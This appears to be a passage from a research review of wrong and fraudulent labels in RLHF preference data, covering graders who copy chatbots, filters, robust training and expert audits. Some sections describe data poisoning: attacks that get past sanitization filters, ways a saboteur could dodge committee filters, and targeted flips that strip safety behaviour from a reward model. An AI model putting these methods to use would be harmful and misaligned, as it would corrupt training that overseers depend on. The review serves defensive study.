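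The method works only if honest graders' labels are related in ways the chatbot's labels don't explain. When graders sometimes work honestly and sometimes copy or guess, this link must be stronger between two honest graders than between two chatbot users, or between a chatbot user and an honest grader. Zhang and colleagues found that this generally held when the developer used the same model as the cheaters. Before they accounted for the developer's labels, GPT-4's preference labels were more informative about an expert's labels than a second expert's were. Afterwards, the link between the two experts was stronger.

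A grader could also form an honest opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. The developer could rule out any gain from this only if its labels explained almost all of what chatbot users have in common, but they did not, even when every label came from the same model.

The researchers tested the method on 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five Mechanical Turk workers, and on the MultiPref pairs. They replaced some graders with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the graders. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original grader scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, a measure known as AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

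| Method | Toxicity labels | Preference pairs | Preference pairs, 10th percentile of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement, given the chatbot's labels | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

On preference pairs, the new method does much better than the three older ones. In the worst tenth of trials, the older methods tended to rank cheaters above honest graders, while the new one still worked reasonably well. It usually beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the chatbot labeled only half the items. If the developer doesn't know which chatbot the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several and keeping each grader's lowest score.

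But the simulated chatbot users copied every label, and both they and the developer used GPT-4. The older methods often did better when there were few chatbot users or when each used a different model. An AUC of 0.85 also still means that many individuals are misclassified, and some original graders scored below the average cheater. A few of those graders may actually have cheated, since nobody knows how they produced their labels.

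The method also detects chatbot use, not incompetence. Suppose a chatbot correctly prefers the answer with the right drug dose, while most graders prefer a friendlier answer with the wrong one. Those graders agree with one another in a way that the chatbot's choices don't account for, so the method rewards them and may penalise a pharmacist who agrees with the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reward the wrong graders if language models became much better than people at the task. This is a bigger problem now than when they tested GPT-4 and four weaker models.

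### Comparing graders with themselves

The self-consistency checks described earlier don't depend on the majority being right, but honest people sometimes fail them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between answers from a chatbot that remembered facts about its users, and repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones, so the researchers used only strong preferences to test their models.

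Removing inconsistent graders can also change whether the majority judges a prompt harmful. This happened for 18.6% of prompts in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, in which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average.

One explanation is that filtering removed noise. Some people did give very erratic scores. One gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to almost the same request in different words. Noise could also make graders look lenient. If someone's true scores average 70 but half their answers are random, their average will fall to 60.

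The other explanation is that filtering removed a point of view, which seems quite possible given how the researchers measured consistency. They grouped prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, then compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme with the spread in random groups of that person's scores. People who give every prompt on a theme a similar score therefore look more consistent than people who distinguish sharply between mild and serious requests. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and another asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves argue that the second is more harmful, but a person who scored them 10 and 70 would seem less consistent on privacy than someone who gave both 60.

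The researchers found no separate cluster of bad graders. Age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted consistency, so a supplier could not easily screen for consistent graders. The researchers also simulated panels of five people per prompt. Panels of more consistent graders reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of less consistent graders did so on 11. It would be useful to also test panels drawn from a random half of the graders, since any smaller pool could change some verdicts.

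Repeating identical prompts would help separate the two explanations, because a careless person's scores would change while a lenient person's would stay low. PluriHarms contains no repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each grader's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each costs $250. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is enough to find only very erratic graders, since even with 20 repeats the standard error on a grader's consistency is about 9 percentage points. They leave open whether filtering graders by consistency improves a reward model.

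### Graders who want to steer the model

Some graders may misreport their preferences because they care how the model turns out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that graders can become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which graders can benefit from exaggerating their preferences.

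Suppose one grader cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both graders are honest, A totals 1 and B totals ¾, so A wins. But if the first grader pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to ½ and B wins. The first grader's satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, while the graders' actual combined satisfaction falls from 1 to ¾.

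A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k graders, any strategyproof rule achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction in the worst case, or a tenth with ten graders. The proof uses the classic result that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options.

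They therefore propose a rule that leaves graders only a small incentive to misreport. It estimates how much each grader values each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five graders value warmth at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the last one claims 10 instead, the average rises from 0.52 to 2.34, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the rule also considers a range of plausible medians and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

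With n labels per grader and d features, the most a grader can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many labels halve it. The bound on the loss in overall quality is roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding graders reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of graders doubles, each must supply four times as many labels to keep the second part constant, even if all the graders want the same thing. The proof also assumes that a known set of features captures everything graders care about, and that the policy can combine these features freely.

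Ordinary RLHF may be harder to manipulate than this suggests. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that pooling everyone's labels is strategyproof if graders always choose the answer they prefer and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Because each grader can only vote for A or B, no one can exaggerate, but a large group with weak preferences can override a small group with strong ones, and the worst-case loss has no limit. On four real datasets, including one with 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers, only a limited share of the possible benefit was lost. However, their model chooses between two answers with probabilities that match the votes, whereas ordinary RLHF pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers.

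*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts graders' weights over time so that honest graders gain more influence or pay. These rules may discourage people who want to promote a viewpoint, but they have little effect on most fraudulent graders, who don't care which answer wins.

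### When most pairs have only one label

Graders can be compared only if they label some of the same items, and in large preference datasets they often don't. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept just one of MultiPref's four labels per pair for training, to imitate typical RLHF data. Jha tried to repeat the comparison of graders on two other datasets but couldn't, because PRISM assigns each conversation to one person and HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without grader identities.

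When errors are random, developers have a good reason to label each pair only once and use any further labels on new pairs. As calculated earlier, random errors in 20% of labels mean that a close comparison needs about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without errors. A majority vote of three cuts the error rate to 10.4%, so the comparison needs only 1.6 times as many pairs. But each pair then needs three labels, which brings the total to 4.8 times as many labels.

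A cheaper option is to have graders overlap on a small sample. Suppose 500 graders label 100,000 pairs, and the supplier gives 5,000 of these to three people each. This adds 10% to the cost and gives each grader about 30 shared pairs. Two graders who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of them, while someone who guesses at random will agree with either on 50%. With 30 pairs, the standard error of a grader's agreement rate is about 9 points, so the supplier can find many of the random guessers but can't rank the other graders precisely.

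The other 95,000 pairs still have only one label, so the supplier can discard a bad grader's work or give it less weight, but it can't check any particular pair against a second opinion. If one pair in twenty requires expertise, each grader's 30 shared pairs will include only one or two that do.

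## How well does filtering a finished dataset work?

A developer who can no longer reach the graders and has only the finished dataset, with a single label for most pairs, can still look for suspect labels and remove them, reverse them or give them less weight in training. In published tests, the best filter usually improved the trained model. But filters also discard many correct labels, and they probably miss most errors on questions that require expertise.

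### Five kinds of filter

The simplest filter uses a reward model trained on the suspect labels themselves. For each pair, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. If the chosen answer scores 0.4 and the rejected one 1.9, the gap is −1.5, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the model gives that label only an 18% chance of being correct. The developer then sorts the pairs by gap and removes or reverses, say, the bottom 20%. This can find isolated mistakes, because a model trained on mostly correct labels will score the rejected answer higher when a label is wrong. It fails if the model has memorised the mistakes or learned them as a pattern.

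A committee reduces this problem by using reward models that other people trained on other data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight models with high scores on RewardBench. Each model scores both answers and votes against the label if it gives the rejected answer the higher score. The developer can act only when all the models vote against the label, or whenever more than half do.

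A developer can also use a language model as a judge to score both answers, and treat the label as wrong if the rejected answer scores higher. The developer should show the answers in random order, since such judges can favour one position. But if a fraudulent grader copied verdicts from the same model, the judge's scores will tend to agree with those verdicts, including the wrong ones.

Influence functions estimate how much one label changed the reward model. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without that label, but doing this for 15,000 labels would take 15,000 training runs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use an approximation instead:

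1. Train a reward model on all the labels.
2. Calculate g_val, the gradient of the model's loss on a small validation set of trusted pairs.
3. Calculate g, the gradient of the loss on one training label.
4. Combine the two: influence = −g_val · H⁻¹g.

H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would raise the loss on the trusted pairs, so the label is suspect. To make the calculation practical, Min and colleagues compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the storage for 15,000 labels from 2.4 terabytes to under 4 gigabytes.

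The method was tested on part of HH-RLHF after 6.56% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers or, in a second test, 4.17% were flipped to favour flattering ones. It detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did. However, each test used a validation set matched to the bias, with 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was short for the first and 171 in which it was free of flattery for the second. A developer therefore has to know which bias to look for and needs trusted labels that expose it.

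Min and colleagues also applied the method to unaltered HH-RLHF labels. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. The filter did find real errors, but it is hard to say how much better it did than chance, because Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with about 37% of the labels in this dataset. The annotators might also have rejected many labels that the filter had passed.

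In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a reward model's internal activity to filter preference pairs. They trained the model on about 102,000 pairs concerning safety, then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 16,384 features, they selected those whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, and used GPT-4o to identify the ones that concerned safety. This left 32 features, including one that responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. A pair gets a low score if the chosen answer activates the unsafe features more, or the safe ones less, than the rejected answer does. The filter removes the pairs with the lowest scores.

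Filtering out 4% of the pairs raised the reward model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.3 to 94.2 with 1 billion parameters and from 94.9 to 96.5 with 3 billion. Removing the same share at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. RewardBench has 740 safety comparisons, so filtering led the smaller model to get about 14 more right.

### A comparison of 13 methods

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. For each cleaned dataset, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better.

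| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of committee, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
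| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep the most varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty of chosen answer, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
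| Difficulty gap, reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

The committee consisted of six reward models. The two prompt methods keep about 6,000 prompts and ignore the labels. The last three methods measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict an answer. They either measure this for the chosen answer alone or compare it between the two answers.

Removing pairs when more than half the committee voted against the label was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Across all methods and datasets, cleaning raised the score in 22 of 52 cases and lowered it in the other 30, so a developer who picked one of these filters without testing it would more likely than not have lowered the score.

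GPT-4o also compared the answers of models trained on cleaned and original data, using 200 prompts per dataset. The model trained after majority removal won or tied on 65% to 77% of prompts. These rates overstate the improvement because they count ties as successes. If two equally good models tied on 30% of prompts, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 65%.

Majority removal also worked well with other training methods, raising the average score in 30 of 32 cases across DPO and seven alternatives. When four other base models were trained with DPO, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered the score in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

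The committee's gains may have come partly from removing bad prompts rather than wrong labels. Keeping only the most complex prompts, without examining any labels, improved three of the four scores. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as unreliable and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The 50 retained pairs they read tended to have clearer prompts.

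One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is especially hard to explain by label quality. Removing pairs by unanimous vote cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing them by majority vote raised it to 8.48, even though the majority vote removes every pair that the unanimous vote does. The main results have no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The scorer is also a reward model, and its scores may reflect the same preferences as the committee's votes.

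GPT-4o did worse than the committee, particularly when both answers were harmful. It had to prefer one, and it kept the original label about half the time, whereas the committee's members tended to disagree and the committee was more likely to remove the pair. Current language models would probably recognise more factual errors than GPT-4o, but a forced choice between two bad answers would still be uninformative.

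The study also has no set of labels known to be correct, so Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't say what share of the errors each filter caught or how many correct labels it removed.

### Why removing usually beats reversing

Five of the benchmark's selection rules came in two versions, one that removed suspect pairs and one that reversed their labels. Removal produced the higher average score in 16 of 20 comparisons.

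Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong. A filter catches 80% of them and also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Flagged labels | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Dataset after removing flagged labels | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| Dataset after reversing flagged labels | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10.5% |

The filter catches most of the errors, but only 30% of the labels it flags are wrong, because correct labels far outnumber wrong ones in the dataset. Removing the flagged labels cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.2%, while reversing them raises it to more than 10%.

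Reversing the flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Of the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues checked, reversal would have corrected 47 and could have spoiled the other 53. Reversal also can't repair a pair in which both answers are bad or the question makes no sense.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, described earlier, improved its reward model by reversing the weakest 20% of labels in its data. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, the same approach lowered the average score on three of four datasets. Reversal may therefore work when a filter is unusually precise, but a developer can't assume it will.

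Even removal helps little when errors are random. By the earlier formula for how many labels a close comparison needs, the original 10,000 labels are as useful as about 8,100 perfectly clean ones, and the 8,650 left after filtering are as useful as about 8,250. The loss of correct labels offsets most of the benefit of cleaner data. Filtering helps more against systematic errors, but those are harder to find.

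### Specialist questions

In the previous example, the filter works equally well on every question. Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 pairs require specialist knowledge. Graders get 40% of these wrong but only about 3% of the rest, so the overall error rate is still 5%. The filter catches 80% of ordinary errors but only 20% of specialist ones, perhaps because the filter also misjudges the fluent false answers that misled the graders. It still flags 10% of correct labels in both groups.

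| | Wrong before filtering | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 300 of 9,500 (3.2%) | 60 of 8,340 (0.7%) |
| Specialist pairs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 430 (37%) |
| All pairs | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 220 of 8,770 (2.5%) |

Filtering halves the overall error rate but hardly changes the error rate on specialist questions. These questions account for 40% of the errors before filtering and 73% afterwards.

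The true result could be worse, because a filter that scores fluent false answers higher will also flag the correct labels that reject them. If it flags half of the 300 correct specialist labels instead of a tenth, 150 correct labels and 160 wrong ones remain. Before filtering, a reward model could have learned to score the true answers in these pairs higher, by a margin of 0.41. After filtering, it would score the false ones slightly higher. Filtering makes the remaining labels less accurate whenever it removes a larger share of the correct labels than of the wrong ones.

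A reward-gap filter is especially likely to do this when most graders share a mistake. In the earlier example where the margin settled at 0.85 in favour of a fluent false answer, labels that chose the false answer have a gap of 0.85 and labels that chose the true answer have a gap of −0.85, so the filter will remove the experts' labels first.

Shi and colleagues suspect that their filter discards "informative yet rare boundary cases" when it removes too much. The smaller reward model's safety score peaked at 94.2 with 4% of pairs removed, then fell to 93.3 at 6% and stayed at about 93.4 up to 10%. Their explanation is plausible, but the fall amounts to six or seven test questions, and the scores alone don't show whether the removed labels were correct.

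A developer could limit the damage by setting a separate removal quota for each subject. This would stop a filter from emptying the chemistry section of a dataset, although it might still remove the wrong chemistry labels.

### How many labels in public datasets are wrong?

Researchers have also used filters to estimate how many errors a dataset already contains. Their results for HH-RLHF differ more than thirtyfold.

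| Test | Share of HH-RLHF flagged |
|---|---|
| The noise-tolerant method R3M gives the label a correction | 1.2% |
| All eight reward models reject the label | 7.1% |
| At least five of eight reward models reject the label | 25.8% |
| The program Cleanlab flags the label | 39.0% |

The second and third figures come from Yeh and colleagues, who checked what the disagreements meant. They sampled 160 pairs at four levels of agreement with the committee. Three annotators reread each pair and could mark both answers as good or both as bad.

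The team then looked at pairs where all eight models and most of the annotators rejected the original label. In 64% of these, the first grader had clearly made a mistake. In one pair where all eight models rejected the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The first grader chose an answer that suggests asking the dog over one that suggests a bed and toys. If 64% of all the labels that every model rejected were mistakes, those mistakes would make up 4.6% of the dataset. The true share of mistakes among these labels may be lower, because the annotators did not reject all of them.

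The larger figure, 25.8%, includes many pairs with no clear winner. In one pair, a user asks which dog breed is smallest. The assistant says it doesn't know in the chosen answer, and asks whether the user has a type of dog in mind in the rejected one. Neither answer helps, so it would make little sense to call the label wrong. At least five models rejected 39% of the labels about harmlessness, compared with 21% of those about helpfulness. The annotators often found both answers in the harmlessness pairs bad. Most of the 25.8% therefore seems to reflect disagreement or poor material, though it also includes real errors.

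The 39% estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which used Cleanlab to flag labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. The paper counts 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, so it appears to have treated each answer as a separate example. If so, the classifier had to predict whether an answer was preferred without seeing the one it was compared with. A mediocre answer can beat a terrible one, so the classifier's predictions would often conflict with the labels even if every label were right.

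The same paper flagged 47.8% of SHP (Stanford's dataset of human preferences), 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures are not directly comparable. For example, the paper used PKU-SafeRLHF's ratings of harm severity, not its preference labels. That may help explain why PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most from majority removal in Yeh and Li's benchmark despite having the lowest estimated error rate.

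### Training that tolerates bad labels

A developer can also keep the suspect labels and limit their effect during training. This avoids a separate cleaning step, but each method depends on an assumption about where the errors are.

The R3M method of Bukharin and colleagues assumes that errors are rare exceptions to an otherwise sound set of preferences. It gives each label its own correction, δ (delta), so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

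P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

A large δ explains away a label that the scores contradict. To stop the model from explaining away everything, training adds a penalty of λ times the size of δ. The best correction for a label with a given margin is

δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − margin).

This limits how hard any label can push the scores. If λ is 0.3, a label with a margin of −3 gets a correction of 3.85, which reduces its push from 0.95 to 0.30. That is about six times the push of a correct label on the same pair, down from twenty times. The correction also weakens an expert's correct label if the model has already learned to prefer the false answer.

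Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. The proof does not cover cases where 5% of labels remain wrong however large the dataset gets, as might happen if a supplier keeps hiring graders from the same pool.

In simulated robot-control tasks, R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. Another experiment used DPO to train Llama 2 on existing human labels, without adding errors, and measured how often Claude 3 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

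| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering by reward gap | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Filtering helped on one task and hurt on the other, while R3M helped on both. R3M corrected 1.2% of labels in the dialogue data (HH-RLHF) and 10.8% in the summarization data. Claude 3's choices matched the original labels less often where R3M had made a correction, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. But the parameter λ affects how many labels R3M corrects, so these percentages are not independent estimates of the error rate.

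*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduces SelectiveRM, a method for ratings of single answers that assumes similar answers deserve similar scores. It represents each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then matches labels to predicted scores. A match is good if it links answers with similar meanings and the label agrees with the score. If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, the method matches only about 80% of the data and leaves out the worst matches.

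The experiments flipped 20% of labels at random. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best existing methods already achieved most of this improvement, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Policies trained against the new reward model also resisted harmful requests slightly better, with HarmBench safety scores rising from 0.727 to 0.745 for one base model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for another.

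This method suits random flips because they contradict the labels on similar answers. The paper concedes that it may not suit systematic errors. If graders consistently reward fluent false answers, their labels will agree with one another, and an expert's correct label will look like the exception. The assumption that similar answers deserve similar labels can also fail on factual questions. Two answers about a drug may differ only in one digit of the dose and have almost the same representation, although one is right and the other dangerous.

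The third method makes no attempt to identify wrong labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build on their earlier result that, in a simplified form of DPO, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount. The size of that shift is

impact = β × distance between the two answers' features.

A pair's impact is the same whichever answer the grader chose, so a developer can calculate it even from suspect data. If the developer believes that at most K labels are flipped, the method removes the K pairs with the greatest impact. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The proof assumes that K is at least the true number of flips and that the policy has a simple mathematical form, which large language models lack.

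In what they describe as a severe stress test, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs from SHP and measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on the unflipped labels. When the attack targeted the pairs with the greatest impact, removing 30% of the data cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version of the method cut it to 0.064. However, that attack flipped the kind of pairs that the method is designed to remove.

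Filtering helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular policy. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distance was 0.130, and also removing the high-impact pairs lowered it to 0.118. With smaller attacks, the loss of clean data could outweigh the benefit of filtering.

This method suits a developer who fears sabotage more than incompetence. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are unrelated to impact, removing the 5% of pairs with the greatest impact leaves about 5% of the remaining labels wrong. The remaining labels, both correct and incorrect, would each have less effect than the ones removed.

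### Attackers who know the filter

A filter that works on ordinary mistakes may not stop someone who knows how it works. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed this for simpler models that classified emails as spam or legitimate, or film reviews as positive or negative. They added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. Despite filtering, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

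They tested five filters, which looked for signs such as an unusually high loss or a long distance from similar examples. None of the older attacks they tried got past these filters, but their own attacks did. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. They also designed some attacks so that the poisoned examples would have a low loss once the model had trained on them, and a filter looking for high loss would miss them.

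Koh and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of help, including the clean training data and the test questions. The attacker could also write new examples, which most graders can't do. The models were simple linear classifiers. The filters were automatic, so a person reading the data might still have noticed something odd.

Still, both tricks have plausible equivalents in preference data. A ring of graders who all make the same mistake on similar answers would produce labels that agree with one another, which SelectiveRM handles badly. If their errors form a simple enough pattern, the reward model will learn it and the labels will have a low loss.

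A grader could also test a label against a committee of public reward models before submitting it. Yeh and Li's filter removes a pair only if at least four of its six models reject the label. A saboteur could therefore evade it by mislabeling only pairs on which at least three models prefer the worse answer. This would restrict the saboteur to a minority of pairs, but probably the ones where good human judgment is most needed.

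Attackers can use the same tools to choose which labels to flip. Shi and colleagues used their safety scores to flip the 0.5% of labels that most strongly taught safe behaviour. The smaller reward model's score on safety fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary chat barely changed. The same number of random flips did no measurable harm. In principle, their filter should find the targeted flips, because reversing a pair also reverses its safety score and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. An attacker who expected that filter could choose pairs with less extreme scores, but would need to flip more of them.

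The high-impact method of Yang and colleagues accounts for this kind of adaptation. Its guarantee holds for any set of up to K corrupted labels, even one chosen by an attacker who knows exactly which pairs the method will remove. The developer still has to guess K, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, while too high a guess discards good data.

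## Which wrong labels can no filter find, and what would expose them?

A filter can find a wrong label only if it conflicts with something else, such as other labels or a fact from outside the dataset. When most graders make the same mistake throughout a subject, their labels agree, and only outside evidence can reveal the mistake. That evidence can come from experts, a capable model or a direct test of the answer, and each has its own costs and errors.

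### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose 100 graders judge the same 10,000 pairs of answers and agree on 9,800. The other 200 pairs concern drug doses. On all of these, the same 70 graders choose answer A and the other 30 choose answer B.

| | If the majority is right | If the minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer in the 200 pairs | A | B |
| The 70 graders | Know the doses | Share a misconception |
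| The 30 graders | Share a misconception | Know the doses |
| Labels in the dataset | 70% A, 30% B | 70% A, 30% B |

A program that receives only the labels gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. If it chooses A, it will be wrong whenever the minority is right. More labels from the same graders will not help, and neither will a better algorithm.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives a more general version of this argument. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, an adversary can create a group that behaves exactly like the reliable raters but with the items shuffled. Both groups are equally consistent, so no one can tell from the ratings which one to believe.

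A developer can break the tie with an assumption about who errs. Majority voting assumes that most graders are right, and the Dawid-Skene method in effect assumes that graders who do well on easy pairs also do well on hard ones. These assumptions are often reasonable, but the developer can't confirm them from the labels. The developer could also use outside evidence, such as learning that the 30 graders are pharmacists. Credential fraud does harm partly by corrupting this evidence, which can lead a developer to trust the wrong group.

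### Is a capable model's knowledge outside evidence?

A language model may already be able to give the right dose, so a developer could use its answer to settle the dispute. The committee filters described earlier use reward models in a similar way.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gets labels from a pretrained model without using any human labels. On a task at which such models far outperform people, it reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels. Five human annotators produced perfectly consistent labels that were only 60% accurate.

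The paper also includes a task designed to make the method fail. The researchers decided that any poem containing the word "sun" was better, but asked the model only which poem was better, so it had no way to know about this preference. A developer's house style or a profession's unwritten standards could cause the same problem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes the information to the pretrained model, which acts as a prior, a set of expectations formed before it sees the task. If the model learned about doses from pharmacology texts that the graders never read, its judgments about doses are new evidence, unless the graders copied their verdicts from the model. But the model may have learned a misconception that is common both online and among graders.

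A developer therefore needs to know how accurate the model is on each subject and whether its errors are independent of the graders'. Someone has to check a sample of its answers to find out, so using a model reduces the need for trusted evidence but does not remove it.

### How many labels must experts check?

Suppose experts check a random sample of n labels from one category, such as drug doses. If a share e of the category's labels is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is

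(1 − e)^n.

If 5% of the labels in a category are wrong, the chance of finding no error is 5.1% in 58 checks and 4.8% in 59. So 59 checks without an error give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the category's labels are wrong. For the same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, the experts would need 299 checks without an error. A small category needs almost as many checks as a large one.

Each category needs its own sample, because a sample from the whole dataset will include few pairs from a rare category. If one pair in twenty requires specialist knowledge, 59 random checks will include only about three such pairs. The samples must be larger if the developer wants 95% confidence in all the categories at once. The table divides the 5% risk of a false assurance equally among the categories and assumes ten minutes per check.

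| Categories | Total checks, 95% confidence in each separately | Checks per category, 95% confidence in all | Total checks, 95% confidence in all | Expert time for that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 590 | 104 | 1,040 | 173 hours |
| 50 | 2,950 | 135 | 6,750 | 1,125 hours |
| 100 | 5,900 | 149 | 14,900 | 2,483 hours |

A large laboratory can afford this, but many good categories will fail. If 2% of a category's labels are wrong, it has a 30% chance of passing 59 checks without an error. Allowing one error lets more good categories pass but raises the number of checks from 59 to 93.

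Experts also make mistakes. An expert who wrongly rejects 5% of correct labels will reject at least one in 95% of 59-check audits, even when every label in the category is correct. A second expert can review the rejected labels, which should be few.

Mistakes that the experts share with the graders are more serious. If the experts recognise only half the wrong labels, they need 119 checks instead of 59, and if they recognise only a fifth, they need 299. If they all hold the same misconception as the graders, no number of checks will reveal it.

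The experts should therefore judge each pair before they see the grader's choice, since wrong advice can mislead even physicians. They should also look up facts instead of relying on memory. A developer should verify the experts' credentials independently, because a supplier that hired unqualified graders may also send unqualified auditors.

An audit by category also depends on choosing the right categories. The smallest backdoor described earlier corrupted 0.5% of its dataset. A random sample of 598 labels would have a 95% chance of including at least one corrupted label, but the auditor would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The auditor would need to see several such labels together to suspect that a secret word caused them.

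### Training with a small clean reference set

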